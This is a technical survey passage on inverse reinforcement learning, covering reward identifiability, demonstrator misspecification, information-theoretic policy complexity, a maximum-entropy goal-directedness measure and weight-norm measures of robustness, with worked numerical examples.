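One remedy is to learn the absorbing state's reward explicitly. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms in environments where every episode has the same fixed length. A robot that falls then lies on the ground until time runs out, so a constant reward gives it no incentive to stay up. Where episodes vary in length, training an agent on a constant reward is a useful check. If it does about as well as an agent trained on the learned reward, the latter's good performance is no evidence that IRL discovered anything about the task.

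### What a policy leaves open

Even with unlimited demonstrations and exact planning, the observer learns only the policy. Under the maximum-entropy model, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α), where Q and V are the soft values of actions and states. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value of the next state from Q gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The policy fixes the first term but says nothing about V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function V will do, as long as every action has a positive probability and γ is below 1. To check this, add γE[V(s′)] to the reward. The result is α log π(a|s) + V(s), and its soft maximum over actions is

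α log Σ π(a|s) exp(V(s)/α) = V(s),

because the action probabilities add to one. V therefore satisfies the soft-value recursion, which has only one solution, and the policy that follows from it is π.

The smallest example has one state and two actions, both of which lead back to it. The demonstrator takes the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Choosing V = 0 gives rewards of log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. Choosing V = 10 adds 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 to both. Only the difference between the rewards, log 4 or about 1.39, is the same for every choice of V.

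Adding a constant to every reward is harmless while the agent has to continue. Now suppose it can also stop, with a reward of 0 and nothing afterwards. Solving the recursion with this third action gives very different predictions:

| V in the original problem | Rewards of the two actions | Chance of stopping at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22, −1.61 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.78, −0.61 | 0.0045% |

The first agent stops after about six steps on average, and the second after about 22,000. The original behaviour doesn't show which prediction is right. Termination bias is the same problem in practice. Because the reward is zero after an episode ends, the constant affects whether the agent prefers to end the episode, and the demonstrations may not support that preference.

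The observer can recover the scale only by assuming a value for α, since doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving α. With α = 2, the difference between the two rewards in the example would be 2 log 4.

With several states, the policy leaves more than a single constant in the reward undetermined. An MDP with n states and k actions has nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so one number per state remains free. Suppose a driver at a junction turns left onto road B half the time and right onto road C otherwise, and both roads lead home. Rewards of zero everywhere would produce this behavior. If we ignore discounting, so would a reward of −5 for turning left and +5 for driving along B.

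The two explanations make different predictions once the map changes. If roadworks send left-turning drivers onto C as well, the first reward still predicts an even split. The second predicts that only 0.7% of drivers turn left, because the −5 remains but the +5 that used to cancel it is gone. If the −5 were attached to arriving at B rather than to turning left, it would disappear along with the +5. Gleave and Toyer prove that terms of this second kind, called potential shaping, leave the maximum-entropy policy unchanged under any transition probabilities. The risk is that the reward for an action includes the consequences that action had on the old map.

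AIRL's unrestricted solution, f = log π, corresponds to V = 0, which describes someone who chooses by immediate reward alone. Cao and colleagues point out that any constant V gives a short-sighted explanation of the same behaviour. A demonstrator who plans carefully and one who never looks ahead can therefore have the same policy but different rewards.

Hand-picked features narrow the choice of reward, because most functions V lead to rewards that the features cannot represent. A neural network that takes both state and action as input rules out far fewer rewards. Another option is to pick one reward from the set by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by least squares and bounds the error in estimating the chosen reward from a finite sample. The bound guarantees that the estimate converges to the chosen reward, which may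 not be the demonstrator's own.

### Using several environments or discount factors

If the aim is only to predict more trips on the same map, any compatible reward will do, but economists often need rewards that remain valid after the environment changes. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish consumers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then simulated tax rates that Denmark had never tried. The study concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off.

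A simple version of the car market shows how more varied data can help. People choose between a car that is cheap to buy and one that is cheap to run. The first saves an amount b now and costs an extra c in every later year, so with α = 1

log odds of the cheap-to-buy car = b − c × γ/(1 − γ).

Suppose buyers with γ = 0.9 choose the car 7.6% of the time. The log odds are then −2.5, so b − 9c = −2.5. Many pairs satisfy this equation, including b = 2 with c = 0.5 and b = 0 with c = 0.28. If buyers with the same preferences but γ = 0.5 choose the car 82% of the time, then b − c = 1.5, and the only solution to both equations is b = 2 and c = 0.5.

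Cao and colleagues prove the general result for two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. They write the reward in terms of each agent's policy and value function, then subtract one expression from the other to get one linear equation for every state and action. The unknowns are the two value functions, so there are usually more equations than unknowns. If the environments differ enough in their effects, the equations either determine the reward up to a constant or have no solution, which means no single reward explains both agents.

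A unique solution can still be very sensitive to noise. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the second group's log odds changes the estimates of b and c by only about 0.01. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the same error changes c by 0.09 and b by 0.8. Cao and colleagues recommend checking the system's singular values, which measure how much it can magnify such errors. They say a well-conditioned system is often essential in practice because policies and transition probabilities are always estimates.

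The argument also assumes that the observer knows the discount factors. If we wrongly assume that the patient buyers have γ = 0.8, the two equations give b = 2.83 and c = 1.33, and the fit is still perfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports the same problem in a toy domain with two experts. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' policies. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With the full set of experts in each domain they designed, a reward fit only under the true discount factors. Adding experts can therefore reveal that the assumed discount factors are wrong, if the experts share a reward.

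Observing an agent under a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. At the last step, only the immediate reward and any known final reward matter, so the action probabilities reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier steps then show how the agent values the states that follow. Kim and colleagues analysed this case for deterministic environments in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The reward must stay the same over time, and the observer needs many complete episodes to estimate how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

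The environment must also let the agent vary how long it spends in each state. In a deterministic environment where the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough. If the agent cannot remain in its starting state, it is enough for that state to lie on two loops whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. For example, if the loops have lengths 2 and 3 and every other state is one step from the starting state, the required horizon is at most seven steps.

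A grid on which every move leads to an adjacent square fails this test. If we colour the squares like a chessboard, the agent alternates between white and black whatever it does, so adding 1 to the reward of every white square doesn't change its decisions. A "stay" action breaks this alternation, because the agent could then remain on white to collect the extra reward.

The same condition affects AIRL's attempt to separate the reward from its consequences. AIRL can write f as

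f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

in the hope that g will be the reward and h the soft value. In a deterministic environment, this works up to a constant at the global optimum, provided that the true reward depends only on the state and that chains of shared predecessors link all states. Two states share a predecessor if an agent could move to either from the same place. On the grid without a "stay" action, white squares share predecessors only with other white squares. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard MuJoCo and Atari benchmarks satisfy the condition.

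Behaviour can at least rule out a reward that depends only on the state. With such a reward, actions in the same state can differ in log probability only because of where they lead. Cao and colleagues express this condition as a system with many more equations than unknowns. If no value function satisfies the equations, no state-only reward explains the policy. In practice, estimated probabilities never satisfy them exactly, so the observer has to judge whether the discrepancy is larger than sampling error.

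### When the demonstrator's errors follow another pattern

*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers both partial identifiability, where several rewards fit even though the model of the demonstrator is correct, and misspecification, where the model is wrong. Partial identifiability makes misspecification hard to detect. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly optimal for some reward, whatever values of α, γ and the transition probabilities we assume. When the reward is unrestricted, a good fit in one environment is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator behaves as the model says.

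The maximum-entropy model assumes that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. Suppose instead that a demonstrator with four actions takes the best one 70% of the time and otherwise picks any of the four at random. The best action then has a probability of 77.5% and each of the others 7.5%. If the four actions lead to equally good futures, fitting the model gives each inferior action a reward that is lower than the best action's by log(77.5/7.5), or about 2.3, whether the action wastes a second or wrecks the car.

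Wulfmeier and colleagues tested their network on demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. The network still performed well, which suggests that the model can learn which states are better even when the noise differs from the kind it assumes. The size of the inferred rewards is less trustworthy, and predictions about risky or unfamiliar choices depend on that size.

A driver's choices can also be more random in some places than in others. Suppose a driver picks the better road 99% of the time at a familiar junction and 60% of the time at a badly signposted one, although the benefit is the same at both. With a single α, the inferred benefit is log 99 = 4.6 at the first junction and log 1.5 = 0.4 at the second. The inferred reward represents confusion as a weak preference, so predictions based on it would underestimate how many drivers would switch to the better road if someone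 improved the signs.

Systematic errors are harder still to handle, because no choice of α represents them. Let b = 2 and c = 0.5 again, but suppose buyers forget about running costs. Their log odds are then 2 instead of −2.5. An analyst who knows b and assumes careful buyers with γ = 0.9 concludes that c = 0, meaning that buyers don't care about running costs. The inferred reward predicts the next sale correctly, but if dealers start to display running costs on every car, buyers will change their choices and the inferred reward won't explain why.

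Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the demonstrator's rewards to be random, as when a robot handles a fragile object and the same grip sometimes breaks it. Matching average returns cannot distinguish two reward distributions that have the same mean but different spreads. Their method instead looks for rewards under which the expert's returns are at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given threshold. They report meaningful reward distributions on synthetic data and on recordings of animals' brain activity and behaviour, and leading results on simulated robots when learning from fixed recordings.

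Wu and colleagues' method assumes the agent's attitude to risk instead of inferring it. In most of the experiments, the policy maximises its average return in the worst 5% of outcomes, plus entropy, and this criterion stays fixed during each run. The results therefore support modelling the spread of rewards, but they don't show that a demonstrator's caution can be distinguished from their preferences using behaviour alone.

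### Why simplicity does not identify the reward

One might hope to avoid all these assumptions by learning how the demonstrator plans along with what the demonstrator wants. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour cannot settle both, even with the help of a preference for simple explanations. They call a rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same policy, as the earlier demonstrator with one state and two actions shows:

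| Planner | Rewards of the two actions | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability proportional to exp(reward) | log 4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Probability proportional to exp(−reward) | 0, log 4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Fixed habit that ignores the reward | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |

The first demonstrator prefers the first action and usually manages to take it. The second prefers the second action but usually fails to take it, and the third has no preference. Someone who wanted to help would make the first action easier for the first demonstrator and the second action easier for the second, and would do nothing for the third.

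Preferring the simplest pair that fits does not rule out the second and third explanations, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns any program for the pair into a program for the policy, so the policy is never much more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. Conversely, adding an instruction to ignore the reward turns a program for the policy into a fixed-habit planner, and a reward of zero takes almost no code. The fixed-habit explanation is therefore at most a fixed number of instructions longer than any other explanation, including the true one. The reversed explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one.

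The true explanation could well be longer than these. A realistic account of a person includes their specific preferences and weaknesses, and which parts of their behaviour come from each. The policy alone doesn't contain that division, so an explanation that leaves it out can be shorter.

A fixed number of instructions may still determine which explanation is shortest, and that number depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for sensible planning would make the sensible explanation shortest, but choosing the language for that command already assumes that the demonstrator plans sensibly. The argument does not rule out every notion of simplicity, but anyone who proposes one must explain why it favours true preferences over convenient ones.

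Observing the demonstrator in more environments helped with the car buyers, but it doesn't help here. In Cao and colleagues' theorem, both agents use a known planner, and only the discount factor or the environment changes. If the planner is unknown, a habit can specify a separate response for each environment, and the reversed planner with the reversed reward still produces the same behaviour as the original pair in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a preference, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

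Maximum-entropy IRL adds such an assumption. It assumes the first planner in the table, takes α, γ and the transition probabilities as given, and fits only the reward. This rules out the reversed explanation and the fixed habit before fitting begins. An L1 penalty favors simple rewards, but only among rewards for that planner. If a driver turns right four times out of five from habit, the estimated value of the right turn will therefore exceed that of the left by log 4, and more data on the same habit will only make that estimate more precise.

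## Measuring a policy's complexity by the information it uses

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of a computer program. The maximum-entropy rule also has a built-in measure of simplicity, but it applies to the policy and does not depend on how long a description the policy needs.

### Commitment, counted in nats

Take a state with k available actions. The uniform policy gives each of them a probability of 1/k, and the relative entropy of a policy π from the uniform policy is

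Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / (1/k) ) = log k − H(π(·|s)).

Since log k doesn't depend on the policy, raising the entropy lowers this divergence by the same amount. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (Leibfried and Grau-Moya, 2019) describes an entropy bonus as a way of keeping a policy close to a uniform reference policy.

The divergence measures how far a policy is from choosing actions uniformly at random. In a state with k actions, it is 0 for a uniformly random policy and ln k for one that always takes the same action. With four actions, the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A policy that takes one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has a divergence of 0.45 nats, about a third of the maximum. Causal-entropy IRL therefore selects the policy closest to uniformly random among those that match the demonstrated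 feature averages.

Over a whole path, raising the entropy remains equivalent to lowering the divergence from uniform only if every path has the same length and every state has the same number of actions. If path lengths vary, an entropy bonus can contribute to termination bias by rewarding extra steps, whereas a divergence penalty does not reward them.

### Whether the policy uses the state

A policy can be fully committed without reacting to anything it sees. Mutual information measures the reaction. If p(a) is the overall share of action a, averaged over the states the agent visits, then

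I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A|S),

where H(A) is the entropy of the overall shares and H(A|S) is the average entropy of the policy within each state. It equals the average relative entropy of π(·|s) from p(a), so it is zero when the policy behaves the same way everywhere.

Suppose an agent visits four states equally often and has four actions in each:

| Policy | Average divergence from uniform | Mutual information |
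|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | ln 4 | 0 |
| A different fixed action in each state | ln 4 | ln 4 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |

The two deterministic policies have zero entropy in every state, so per-state entropy does not distinguish them. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) points out that for a deterministic policy, mutual information reduces to the entropy of the overall action shares. This entropy is 0 if the agent always takes action 1 and ln 4 if it uses all four actions equally often.

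Most people would call "always take action 1" a simpler policy than matching the action to the state, since an agent can follow it without being able to tell the states apart. But the two policies have the same entropy, so if matching earns even slightly more reward, the entropy rule ranks it above the constant policy for any entropy coefficient α.

Adding and subtracting H(A) shows how the measures are related:

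average divergence from uniform = I(S; A) + (log k − H(A)).

The second term measures how unevenly the agent uses its actions overall. An entropy bonus discourages both state-dependence and uneven use, while a penalty on mutual information discourages only state-dependence.

Mutual information is a limited measure of complexity. Any one-to-one assignment of actions to the four states gives ln 4, whether or not it follows an obvious pattern. The value also depends on how often the agent visits each state. If one state accounts for 97% of visits and the others for 1% each, the same assignment gives only 0.17.

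When actions are continuous, a deterministic policy that varies smoothly with the state can have infinite mutual information. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* sorts actions into bins before computing the entropy. Making the bins ten times narrower adds roughly ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the entropy for each dimension of the action, so comparing policies requires using the same bins.

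High mutual information can also be desirable. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses it as a sign of good demonstrations. An operator who repeats one action in every state is perfectly predictable, but a robot that copies the operator doesn't learn to respond to what it sees.

### Letting the reference policy adapt

The uniform policy is only one possible reference. For any reference ρ that ignores the state,

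average divergence from ρ = I(S; A) + (relative entropy of p from ρ).

The last term is zero only when ρ equals the agent's overall action shares, and this best-fitting ρ gives mutual information. Any other ρ gives an upper bound on mutual information. A uniform ρ, for example, gives the commitment measure. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the upper bound to limit how much a policy depends on the state without computing the exact shares.

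Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx (2019) turn this into a training method in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*. They call ρ an action prior and learn it alongside the policy. As with any reference policy, the best policy for a given prior is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q(s, a)/α). After each step, they move ρ slightly towards the policy's action probabilities in the current state, so ρ comes to approximate each action's overall share.

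An adapted prior makes no difference if all actions are equally useful overall. Suppose instead that one of four states occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each. Each state has its own correct action, which earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. Actions don't affect which state comes next. The table shows the chance of a correct action under the best policy for each rule.

| α | Uniform prior, any state | Learned prior, common state | Learned prior, rare states | Average reward, uniform and learned |
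|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 80.2% | 98.7% | 37.2% | 0.80, 0.80 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 100% | 0% | 0.48, 0.70 |

At α = 0.4, both rules earn the same reward, but the learned prior concentrates the mistakes in the rare states. Above α = 1/ln 7, or about 0.51, the learned-prior policy always takes the action that suits the common state. It is then deterministic and uses no information about the state. With a uniform prior, raising α further brings the policy closer to random choice, and the average reward falls towards 0.25.

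Leibfried and Grau-Moya found the same contrast in a grid world. When the penalty dominates, values approach those of random behaviour if the prior is uniform, and those of the best policy that ignores the state if the prior is learned.

Enami and Kashima (2025), in *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems*, prove a similar result for linear systems with quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. If the penalty is strong enough, the best policy is deterministic and ignores the state. If the penalty is weak but positive, the best policy is random and responds to the state, under mild conditions on the system. Strengthening the penalty never increases the total mutual information, but it can first add randomness to the policy and then remove it. In a five-step example, the prior had some randomness at every step with a penalty weight of 10⁻⁶ and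 none with a weight of 10⁴. At weights of 1 and 100, it could be random in some directions of the control input but not in others.

Learning the prior also makes the optimisation harder. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that alternately optimising the policy and the prior converges if the state frequencies and the values of later states are held fixed. In a real task, a new policy changes how often the agent visits each state, so the standard convergence proofs no longer apply. The policy can also lose an action permanently, because no finite reward can restore an action whose prior probability has reached zero.

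In IRL, a learned prior would change which behaviour counts as evidence of a preference. If a driver turns right four times out of five from habit, a prior of 0.8 and 0.2 explains the behaviour with no reward at all. But a driver who turns right just as often because they prefer it at every junction would get the same prior and the same reward of zero. Using a learned prior means assuming that whatever is constant across states is habit, which is another assumption that we cannot check from behaviour alone.

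### Experiments with a learned prior

In the main comparisons, agents were trained on a known reward. Grau-Moya and colleagues began with two grid worlds, where agents gained 9 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. They compared their method, which learns its prior, with soft Q-learning, which uses a uniform prior, and ordinary Q-learning, which has no penalty. They trained each method for 250,000 steps with ten random seeds. Their method clearly performed best in a corridor of 3 by 20 squares with the goal at the right-hand end, where moving right is nearly always useful. All three methods did about equally well in an 8-by-8 world where the agent had to move left exactly once.

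They then trained agents on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each, and scored them on a scale where random play is 0 and a human is 100. The learned prior's median score across games was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than that of DQN, a standard deep-learning version of Q-learning. The mean scores, using each agent's best result during training, were 413 for the learned prior, 389 for soft Q-learning and 356 for DQN.

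The learned prior had the best score in 11 of the games. It scored higher than soft Q-learning in 12 games and lower in 7, a result at least as good as would occur 18% of the time if each game were a coin flip. This only suggests an advantage over a uniform prior, and the difference varies a lot between games: the learned prior scored 394 against 231 in *Up'n Down*, but 575 against 681 in *Star Gunner*.

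An agent with a learned prior also explores differently, because its random moves follow the prior. To separate this effect from the penalty's effect on the learned values, Grau-Moya and colleagues gave soft Q-learning the same exploration rule on eight games. Soft Q-learning improved slightly but still did worse than the agent with the learned prior, so most of the gain probably came from the penalty. They acknowledge that the method could fail when an action is essential once but harmful everywhere else, because the prior might make that action too rare for the agent to discover its use. The rare states in the earlier table have the same problem.

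These results are more about learning than about the complexity of the final policy. Grau-Moya and colleagues let the penalty fade as training progressed so that it wouldn't limit the agent's eventual performance. A higher score therefore does not show that the finished policy uses less information.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the comparison to continuous actions on simulated robots in MuJoCo, with ten seeds per experiment. Their baseline was Soft Actor-Critic, implemented identically except for its uniform prior. The learned prior did consistently better on the robots with fewer joints. It did much better on only some of the more complex ones, notably the four-legged Ant. They suggest that the learned prior can hold an agent back by favouring actions similar to those the agent took in the past.

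In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Sims (2026) kept the penalty and measured how much information the policies used. They trained agents in two small grid worlds with hazards, Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, using penalty weights from 0 to 5 and 50 seeds. Policies with lower mutual information earned less reward. These policies still depended on the state mainly where mistakes lose a lot of reward, such as along the cliff edge. Wu and Sims propose that people also take longer to decide in such places, but they did not fit the model to human data.

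In a second experiment, the agents trained on 20 maps in turn, with 100 episodes on each. Wu and Sims measured the drop in average return from the last 20 episodes on one map to the first 20 on the next. Stronger penalties made the drop smaller but lowered the return that agents eventually reached on each map. A small drop is ambiguous, since an agent that earns −50 on both maps has no drop. At the strongest penalties, returns sometimes rose after a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents that were still learning. They varied only the penalty on mutual information, so the experiment doesn't show whether an entropy bonus would have had the same effect.

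### Goal-directedness under the maximum-entropy model

A policy may commit to particular actions for no apparent purpose. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the maximum-entropy model to measure how far a reward accounts for what an agent does. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

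For a given reward, let π_β be the maximum-entropy policy when the reward is multiplied by β. Large values of β describe an agent that rarely errs, β = 0 gives the uniform policy, and negative values describe an agent that seeks low reward. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

MEG(π) = max over β of E( Σₜ [ log π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log(1/k) ] ),

where the expectation follows the behaviour of the actual policy π. It is the improvement in log probability over a uniform guess, using the most favourable β. When the reward is unknown, the maximum also covers every reward in a chosen class, and the best reward is then the one that maximum-likelihood IRL would find.

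In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and earns 1 for reaching it and −1 otherwise. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which reproduces the 80% exactly. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69. In general, a uniform policy scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum, which is log k summed over all decisions. A uniquely worst policy also scores the maximum, because β can be negative.

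Choosing the best β also makes the score independent of the reward's units. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the rewards would improve the perfect mouse's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse and its goal would be unchanged.

The definition is closely related to commitment. Expanding the logarithm gives

MEG(π) = (divergence of π from uniform) − (smallest divergence of π from any π_β),

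with both divergences summed over the path. The score is thus the part of a policy's commitment that the reward explains. It doesn't require the policy to use what it sees. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always runs right scores 0.69 with a mutual information of zero.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent earns 10 on the goal square, −10 on cliff squares and −1 elsewhere. With a probability of 0.3, wind pushes it an extra square towards the cliff. In one experiment they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. They used the environment's own reward, then searched for a better-fitting reward with a small neural network:

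| Goal squares | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They explain the decline by saying that more policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of a deliberate aim. However, the score rises again at four squares. The scores in the last column stay high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its route better. With one goal square, the search found a reward that scored lower than the environment's own. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound.

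In the other experiment, they replaced a share of the optimal policy's actions with random ones. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the environment's reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for the best reward found fell from 26.1 to 0.09. Even 2.4 is surprisingly low. With four actions, a policy that acts at random 10% of the time keeps about three-quarters of the commitment of a deterministic one, yet the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The likely reason is that, under the model, mistakes that lose a lot of reward should be much rarer than mistakes that lose little, while these random moves are as likely to lead over the cliff as anywhere else. An agent that pursues the goal most of the time can therefore score low because its errors don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

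The score also depends heavily on what the reward may refer to. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the reward can depend directly on the agent's own actions. This follows from Cao and colleagues' result that an unrestricted reward can explain any policy. With such a reward, MEG is just the policy's divergence from uniform. If the reward instead leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide.

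MEG has other limits. Computing it requires running different policies in the environment, which may be intractable in large environments. The score covers only situations that the agent actually encounters, so two policies that differ in a single action at the start can lead to different parts of the environment and receive very different scores.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their examples is a maze in which every route ends in a black hole, so moving randomly reaches it as well as any other policy does. The definition clearly gives a score of zero here, because all policies earn the same reward. But zero is also the highest possible score in that maze, so the score cannot distinguish a mouse that wants to reach the black hole from one that doesn't care.

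Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food, and its behaviour in one maze may fit all three. In CliffWorld, for example, the same policy scores 18.9 for reaching any of four squares and at least 35.4 for a narrower goal. They also point out that the model has one agent acting in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and predicting that move requires a model of what each mouse expects the other to do.

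## Measuring a policy's complexity from its network weights

Mutual information and goal-directedness depend only on how a policy behaves, so two networks that choose actions with the same probabilities get the same score. Statistical learning theory also measures complexity from a network's weights. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, researchers use these measures to predict how much worse the network will do on new examples than on those it was trained on.

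*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) examines whether these measures also predict how robust a policy is to noisy observations, and whether an entropy bonus during training reduces them. The agents learned from known costs rather than from rewards inferred from demonstrations, so the results apply to IRL only through its inner reinforcement-learning step.

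### Three measures and why they might predict robustness

In the experiments, a neural network takes an observation x and returns the mean μ(x) of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its action. The standard deviation σ is a separate learned parameter that has the same value in every state. All the measures concern the weights of the network that computes the mean.

The simplest measure is the norm of all the weights together, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. Networks with small weights tend to compute smoother functions.

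Another measure multiplies the norms of the separate layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies an activation function to every entry. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and the usual activation functions never stretch differences any further. For an observation error ε, this gives

‖μ(x + ε) − μ(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ … ‖Wₗ‖ ‖ε‖.

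If a policy network has two layers with norms of 2 and 3, the product of the norms is 6, so an input error of 0.1 can change the mean action by at most 0.6. A small product therefore limits how much noise can change the mean action. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues compute the product with four matrix norms, including the spectral norm.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose the first layer multiplies one signal by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.1 and 10, respectively, and adds them. With ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, the output for positive signals is the sum of the two original signals. Its steepest rate of change is √2, or about 1.4, but the product of the spectral norms is about 100.

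Reacting less is also not always safer, because an unstable system needs correction. Suppose a deviation x grows by half at every step unless the controller reduces it, and the controller sees x with a random error ε:

next x = 1.5x − k(x + ε).

The gain k is the strength of the correction. The table shows the long-run average of x² as a multiple of the variance of the sensor noise.

| Gain k | Average squared deviation ÷ noise variance |
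|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.89 |
| 0.51 | 13.1 |

Lowering the gain from 1.5 to 0.83 makes the system more robust, but lowering it further reduces robustness. At 0.5 or below, the deviation grows without limit. A small product of norms can therefore indicate robustness only among policies that still perform the task.

The last measure concerns flatness. An optimum is flat if small changes to the weights hardly change the cost. The traditional argument for flat optima is that they tolerate imprecise weights, so a short description of the network is enough, and a network with a short description has less room to overfit. The direct way to measure flatness is from the second derivatives of the expected cost. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix instead:

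I(θ) = −E[ ∇² log π_θ(u|x) ],

where θ stands for the weights, u is the action, and the average covers the states the agent visits and the actions it takes. Its trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If we add independent random noise with a small variance s² to every weight, the relative entropy between the original and altered policies averages about ½s² times the trace. A small trace thus means that the action probabilities hardly react to small changes in the weights.

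The connection with flatness is less direct. The second derivatives of the expected cost contain the same terms as the Fisher matrix, weighted by the costs, plus further terms. Multiplying every cost by ten makes the optimum ten times as sharp but leaves the Fisher trace unchanged. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues claim only that the two "might be related".

### Chaotic systems with noisy observations

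They tested the measures on two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly, so a small sensor error can have large consequences. The Lorenz system has three variables and comes from a simplified model of convection. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes a pattern that varies along a line, such as a flame front. In both, the agent can influence the system and receives a penalty c at every step.

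Training minimises the discounted cost minus an entropy bonus:

E[ Σ γʰ c(xₕ, uₕ) ] − αₘ E[ Σ γʰ H(π(·|xₕ)) ],

where αₘ is the entropy coefficient after m steps of training. The published equation has a plus sign before the second term, which would penalise randomness. This is evidently a slip, because the paper describes the objective as promoting entropy.

The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For each system, they chose five starting values of the entropy coefficient, including zero, and trained ten models with each value. Training took one million steps on Lorenz and two million on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, always with exact observations. The coefficient fell steadily and reached zero after a quarter of training.

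For the remaining three-quarters of training, all the agents minimised the same cost, so any lasting difference must come from where the early bonus had led them. In maximum-entropy IRL, the bonus lasts until the end and determines the final policy. The bonus itself may also differ. The researchers used the default settings of Stable-Baselines3, whose documentation for *PPO* lists the entropy coefficient as part of the loss calculation. A bonus of this kind rewards randomness in the states that the agent has just visited, whereas a soft value also rewards reaching states where the agent can act randomly later.

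After training, the researchers added noise of three different strengths to the observations. They define the excess risk under noise as

R = J(noisy observations) − J(exact observations),

where J is the expected discounted cost without any entropy term. Their plots show the rate of excess risk, which is R divided by J(exact observations). Each trial began near one of the system's equilibria, two for Lorenz and three for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky.

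| As the entropy setting rises | Lorenz | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of excess risk | Tends to fall throughout | Falls, then rises, especially at the largest setting |
| Product of layer norms | Tends to fall throughout | Falls, then rises, especially at the largest setting |
| Fisher trace across states | Centred lower for the most robust agents | Least spread at intermediate settings, with heavy upper tails at zero and at the largest setting |

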